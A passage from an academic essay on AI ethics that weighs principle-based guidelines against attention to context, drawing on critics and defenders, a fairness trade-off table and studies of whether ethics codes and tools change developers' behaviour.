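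So the Act can apply to some corporate research, but it then requires mostly risk management, documentation and technical safeguards. None of this obliges anyone to ask whether the research should go ahead. Wernick and Meding worry about the opposite problem, that academic researchers will face the same duties as large companies without the time, money or expertise to meet them. Norms with penalties can also burden people who have much less power than the companies Rességuier and Rodrigues had in mind.

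Rességuier and Ufert expected the Act to influence research even with an exemption, because researchers have to plan for a system's eventual sale. Wernick and Meding likewise find that companies need to start planning for compliance during development. Companies therefore have a reason to consider the rules early if they plan to sell a high-risk system, but much less reason if they are doing basic research.

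A company that set up a committee would also have to give it a wider remit than usual. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that research ethics committees traditionally review only research on human subjects, so many AI projects go unreviewed, including many that reuse public datasets. Some universities are now reconsidering their procedures. *Ethics Review of AI research* (2025) describes a workshop the University of Oxford held with outside experts and others as part of a review of its procedures.

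A university committee can usually hold up a project until the researchers answer its questions. A private company would decide whether its committee had that power, and could take it away when a product was running late. Rességuier and Rodrigues ask policy-makers only to "encourage" such committees. A company's committee could itself become a form of ethics washing without the independent external oversight that Wagner made a condition of taking ethics seriously.

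## Defenders of principles, harsher critics and the evidence

### Specifying and balancing

Rességuier and Rodrigues base part of their case on bioethics. They describe Tom Beauchamp and James Childress as deriving answers, in their textbook, from four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Critics later found this approach too abstract and not attentive enough to particulars, and Rességuier and Rodrigues ask whether AI ethics is repeating the mistake.

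Beauchamp and Childress would dispute the word "deriving". On their account, nobody can get an answer from a principle alone. A doctor or ethics committee first has to specify the principle by working out what it requires in a given kind of case. Respect for autonomy becomes a rule that doctors need a patient's informed consent before operating, and then a further rule about patients who arrive unconscious. If two principles conflict, as when keeping a patient's secret would endanger someone else, the doctor has to weigh them in light of the facts. Both steps require attention to context, so a defender can say the essay describes principles that people have only half applied.

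Brent Mittelstadt objected in 2019 that AI lacks what made this method work in medicine. Doctors share a goal and have institutions, such as review boards, that help turn principles into rules. AI developers work on everything from medicine to criminal sentencing and war. Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, accepts the difference but thinks principles apply to AI anyway. Beauchamp and Childress base their principles on a "common morality" that they believe holds for everyone everywhere. If such a morality exists, it applies to AI developers too. But, as Mittelstadt pointed out, developers still lack the committees and accumulated cases through which doctors learned to apply it.

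Defenders also credit principles with changing professional culture. Many doctors once assumed that "doctor knows best". After respect for autonomy became a central principle of medical ethics, a doctor who ignored a patient's wishes risked the disapproval of colleagues. A doctor who believes in autonomy will also check that the patient understands the options, rather than just collect a signature. Similarly, developers who constantly discuss fairness might come to care about more than speed and scale, and might comply more willingly with the law.

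This is a good reply to the "toothless" charge because it treats principles as a support for regulation, not a replacement. It is also close to Rességuier and Rodrigues's idea of normative capacity, since principles would help form the people who pay attention. But medicine acquired consent laws and review boards around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the principles achieved on their own.

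### Munn's attack and Lundgren's reply

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes much further than Rességuier and Rodrigues, arguing that AI principles are useless, and also dangerous because they take money and expertise away from better work. Munn uses Rességuier and Rodrigues's 2020 article to support the charge that principles are toothless, but lists their 2021 essay only in the bibliography.

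The argument is somewhat persuasive, since a company can define a word like "beneficence" to suit a product it has already decided to build. Even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. Computer science students learn little ethics and then enter an industry with a well-documented record of sexism and racism, so a code written for one product comes too late to change much. In 2019, Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but the council had no power to stop any of them.

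Munn would redirect the effort to "AI justice", which examines who holds power and involves the groups that AI harms most, and to detailed technical work on measurable faults. The technical work uses tools such as model cards, which report how well a model works for different groups, and datasheets, the dataset documentation that Rességuier and Rodrigues also recommend. Much of the rest of Munn's proposal also resembles their recommendations.

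The main disagreement is about whether to keep the principles, and Munn's own proposals suggest keeping them. One is an auditing framework in which developers check at each stage whether their work matches their organisation's principles. Munn gives no figures for what organisations spend on principles and no evidence that the money would otherwise go to audits.

Lundgren's *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) replies to Munn and cites neither of Rességuier and Rodrigues's papers. However, one of the guidelines it cites is a 2020 SIENNA framework that Lundgren and Rességuier wrote with three colleagues.

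Lundgren accuses Munn of cherry-picking bad guidelines. The main counterexample is a set of guidelines that Lundgren co-wrote for another project, SHERPA. It has more than 70 detailed requirements under seven general principles. For example, developers have to assess whether the make-up of a dataset could create unfair bias, and an organisation that applies a system to its own workers has to inform and involve them in advance. Lundgren considers a requirement usable if a non-ethicist can tell whether a developer has met it. Lundgren also says Munn is "knocking on open doors", because many guidelines already call for consultation, audits and transparency.

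This convincingly answers the claim that guidelines are always vague, but it is less convincing against the claim that they are useless, because developers may ignore even a very precise requirement. Some of the requirements also fail Lundgren's own test. For example, two honest inspectors could easily disagree about whether a company had established a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior".

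Lundgren agrees that guidelines cannot be enforced on their own and leaves enforcement to law, standards and the market. One of Lundgren's models is the CE mark, which manufacturers themselves put on a product to declare that it meets EU standards. But using the mark falsely is illegal, so the example supports regulation at least as much as self-regulation.

### Respect for established norms

Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, also wants AI ethics to turn to context, but does not cite the 2021 essay and objects to principles for a different reason. Mussgnug argues that when ethicists write new principles for AI, they encourage the idea that AI is new moral territory. Developers can then treat the existing rules of medicine or journalism as optional, although everyone else in those fields has to follow them.

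The argument builds on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", according to which each social setting has its own norms about how personal information should flow. People tell a therapist things they would not tell an advertiser, and expect the therapist not to pass them on. A mental health chatbot that shares users' data for targeted advertising breaks this norm.

Mussgnug extends the theory to professional standards of all kinds. Psychiatrists diagnose patients by ruling out possible conditions one by one, and consider how a patient's culture or the diagnosis itself might affect the result. A program that infers depression from statistical patterns does neither. In international development, researchers use satellite images and phone data to estimate poverty cheaply. Poverty specialists would validate the measures behind these estimates, but these researchers often don't. The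 estimates can miss cases of extreme poverty, and aid may then go to the wrong places.

This gives a developer more guidance than a general instruction to pay attention, because a field's norms reflect what its practitioners have learned from past mistakes. But people who apply the ethics of care also ask whom those norms serve. The Chicago police could have defended how they used the heat list by saying that watching and questioning suspects was established practice.

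Mussgnug anticipates this and asks for "prima facie respect" for established norms, "not deference". Some norms rest on racism, sexism or colonial history, and the arrival of AI can be a good time to change them. So the disagreement with care ethics is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. Mussgnug puts it on whoever wants to depart from a norm, while a care ethicist would often put it on those who benefit from the norm. Mussgnug's rule seems better suited to psychiatry, where the norms mostly protect patients, than to policing.

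### Is the neglect of context built in?

Rességuier and Rodrigues think it is. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin seem to agree, but they use "principlism" to mean a distance that creates "a blind attachment to guidelines and principles". They take the idea from Huber and Munro, who call it "ethical violence" because people can use ethical principles to justify cruelty. Principlism in this sense neglects context by definition, which leaves open whether someone could hold the same principles and still look carefully at each case.

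The SHERPA guidelines show that a general document can at least direct people to context. One requirement is that developers balance a system's performance against how well they can explain it, and the right balance depends on the use. Accuracy may matter more in healthcare, and explanation in policing. This is still fairly coarse, since it distinguishes sectors but not the situations within them. An explanation of someone's heat-list score would not show what the police did with it.

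Lundgren also proposes designing some technologies for the most demanding context. A developer would make privacy protection strong enough for the place where privacy is most at risk and use it everywhere. This removes the need to study each context, but it is not really a way of paying attention to context. It works well where strong privacy has few drawbacks, and less well where auditors need personal data to find bias.

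Lundgren's best argument is that vagueness can be useful. Suppose a bank uses a program to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. In one group of 100 people, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. In both groups the program flags 80% of the people who would default and wrongly flags 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
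| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The program is fair in one sense, because the error rates are equal, but unfair in another, because a flag is much less reliable for someone in group B. As long as the program wrongly flags anyone, the bank cannot make the flags equally reliable without making the error rates unequal. With a precise definition of fairness, people would have to make the same choice for every use of such programs, from loans to cancer screening, while the vague principle "be fair" lets them choose according to the case.

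So the wording of a principle inherently neglects context, but people applying it need not. Rességuier and Rodrigues are right about bare lists of principles, which leave readers to work out what each principle requires in a particular case. But they go too far in calling this neglect "constitutive" if they also mean to include people who do that work.

Researchers could test how much this matters in practice by giving the same case file to two groups, one trained to specify principles and the other to start from the people and relationships involved. If the first group kept missing problems that the second found, such as the conditions of data workers, Rességuier and Rodrigues would have good evidence that principles narrow people's attention even when used well.

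### Who decides what is important?

The bank can learn a great deal about its choice by paying attention to context. It may discover that people in group B have no other lender, so a wrong flag does them more harm. Somebody still has to judge whether this extra harm matters more than the other kind of fairness, and learning more about the applicants will not settle that.

As a care ethicist could point out, people can make this judgement about a particular case without a rule. But the next applicant will want to know whether the bank will treat them the same way. To answer, the bank has to give a reason that covers both cases, and that reason is already a modest principle.

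Lists of principles don't settle conflicts either. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that principles can conflict and leave people unsure which takes precedence. Both approaches therefore depend on someone's judgement, and the authors differ on whose it should be.

Lundgren would let the developers or users of a system choose, as long as they announce their choice so that customers can go elsewhere. Lundgren admits that this works less well if the products are all similar. The approach also does little for people who are not customers, such as a resident whom the police have given a risk score.

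Munn wants developers to work with groups they rarely consult, including children, migrants and people of colour. Rességuier and Rodrigues likewise want developers to work with affected communities. None of the three explains what to do when these groups disagree with one another.

Mussgnug puts the norms of the setting first but deliberately avoids a strict definition of "context", and it is not always clear what the setting is. A company might regard its mental health chatbot as a consumer app, for which targeted advertising is normal, while a psychiatrist would regard it as a form of care. Whoever classifies the chatbot largely decides which norms apply, and the company has an obvious interest in the looser ones.

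Part of this dispute could be tested by having several panels of developers, social scientists and affected people study the same conflict in detail and decide separately. If the panels usually agreed without appealing to a common principle, attention to context could settle more than its critics think. If they agreed on the facts but remained divided, they would need a principle or an accepted procedure, such as a vote or an appeal to a court. But no experiment can establish who ought to have the final say, because that is a political question.

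### Do codes and tools change what developers do?

The best-designed test of a code is fairly old. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, studied the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. They gave an online questionnaire to 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. For each of 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions programmers had posted on a web forum, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

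The researchers randomly assigned 78 participants to see a short version of the code, with a link to the full text. They told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' responses showed no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

Munn cites this study as showing that developers "did not alter their established ways of working". But the researchers asked people what they would do rather than observing them at work, and people may answer more virtuously than they act. The control group also received an ethical reminder, so the study compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no appeal at all.

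The study could also have missed a real effect. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code of ethics chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others, but even this gap was not statistically significant. In another dilemma, a code of ethics could change little because 59 of the 63 students already preferred staying late at the office to taking the company's source code home. McNamara and colleagues also mention earlier research on codes of ethics in other fields. Several studies found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no effect.

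Their most interesting result, which was unrelated to the code, came from a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cheated on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal was willing to write such software, while those who did not mention it were more willing. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result gives some support to one of Rességuier and Rodrigues's recommendations, that educators and ethicists should share real cases of harm.

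Munn also cites interviews that Vakkuri and colleagues conducted at five companies developing AI. Every interviewee considered ethics important but said that their development practices did not take it into account. The interviews are evidence of a gap between principles and practice in 2019, but they do not show that better guidance would have failed to close it.

Silva, Moreira and colleagues (2025) tested tools that are meant to be practical. In *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models*, they surveyed 213 AI ethics tools and selected four checklists or questionnaires. One was ALTAI, the assessment list by the same High-Level Expert Group that wrote the EU's seven requirements, and another was Model Cards, which Munn recommends. They used these four in 35 hours of interviews with the developers of four Portuguese language models, and asked the developers how useful they found the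 tools.

The tools helped developers think about general ethical issues with language models, but did not help them identify harms particular to Portuguese-language models or cover features such as idiomatic expressions. Rességuier and Rodrigues could have predicted this for ALTAI, which grew out of a list of principles. But Model Cards are closely related to the datasheets they recommend, so the result also raises a doubt about their own proposal. A form with the same questions for every model can miss what is unusual about a particular one, whether the form was based on principles or on context.

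The study reports only what the developers of a few models thought, and developers may not know about harms to the people who use their models. The models already existed, so the study cannot show whether any of the tools would have led someone to build a different model.

Tools for putting AI ethics principles into practice far outnumber tests of those tools. In *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024) propose a method that begins with surveys about a system's possible impact. Evaluators use the answers to rate the impact for each principle, and developers then receive recommendations suited to that rating, including how to carry them out. The method is sensible, but they acknowledge that many of the earlier attempts to turn principles into practice have yet to be deployed.

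AI agents that write software have since made the older studies less relevant. Cheong and colleagues observe that an agent adding a feature may also determine how long the feature keeps user data, or whether a blind person can use it with a screen reader. If a developer approves the agent's work without noticing these choices, it's possible that nobody made them deliberately. They consider it an open research question whether relying on agents makes developers worse at noticing ethical issues. They advise teams to decide which choices an agent must refer to a person, and to pair written instructions with checks.

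This is a problem for an ethics of attention, which depends on somebody paying attention. It may be an opportunity for principles, because a team can write them into an agent's instructions. Researchers could run the same programming task hundreds of times with and without a principle and compare the results, which would be much easier than recruiting hundreds of developers. But this would show only whether agents follow principles, not whether people do.

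The best test for people would be a trial inside companies. Researchers could randomly give some teams a short ethics code, others a code and an expert to interpret it, and others a review with social scientists and affected communities. All the teams would need the same amount of time for ethics, since extra time alone might help. Outsiders who did not know which approach each team had used would then compare the products and any harm they caused after release. They would also need to see the projects that teams changed or abandoned, which few companies would want to show them.
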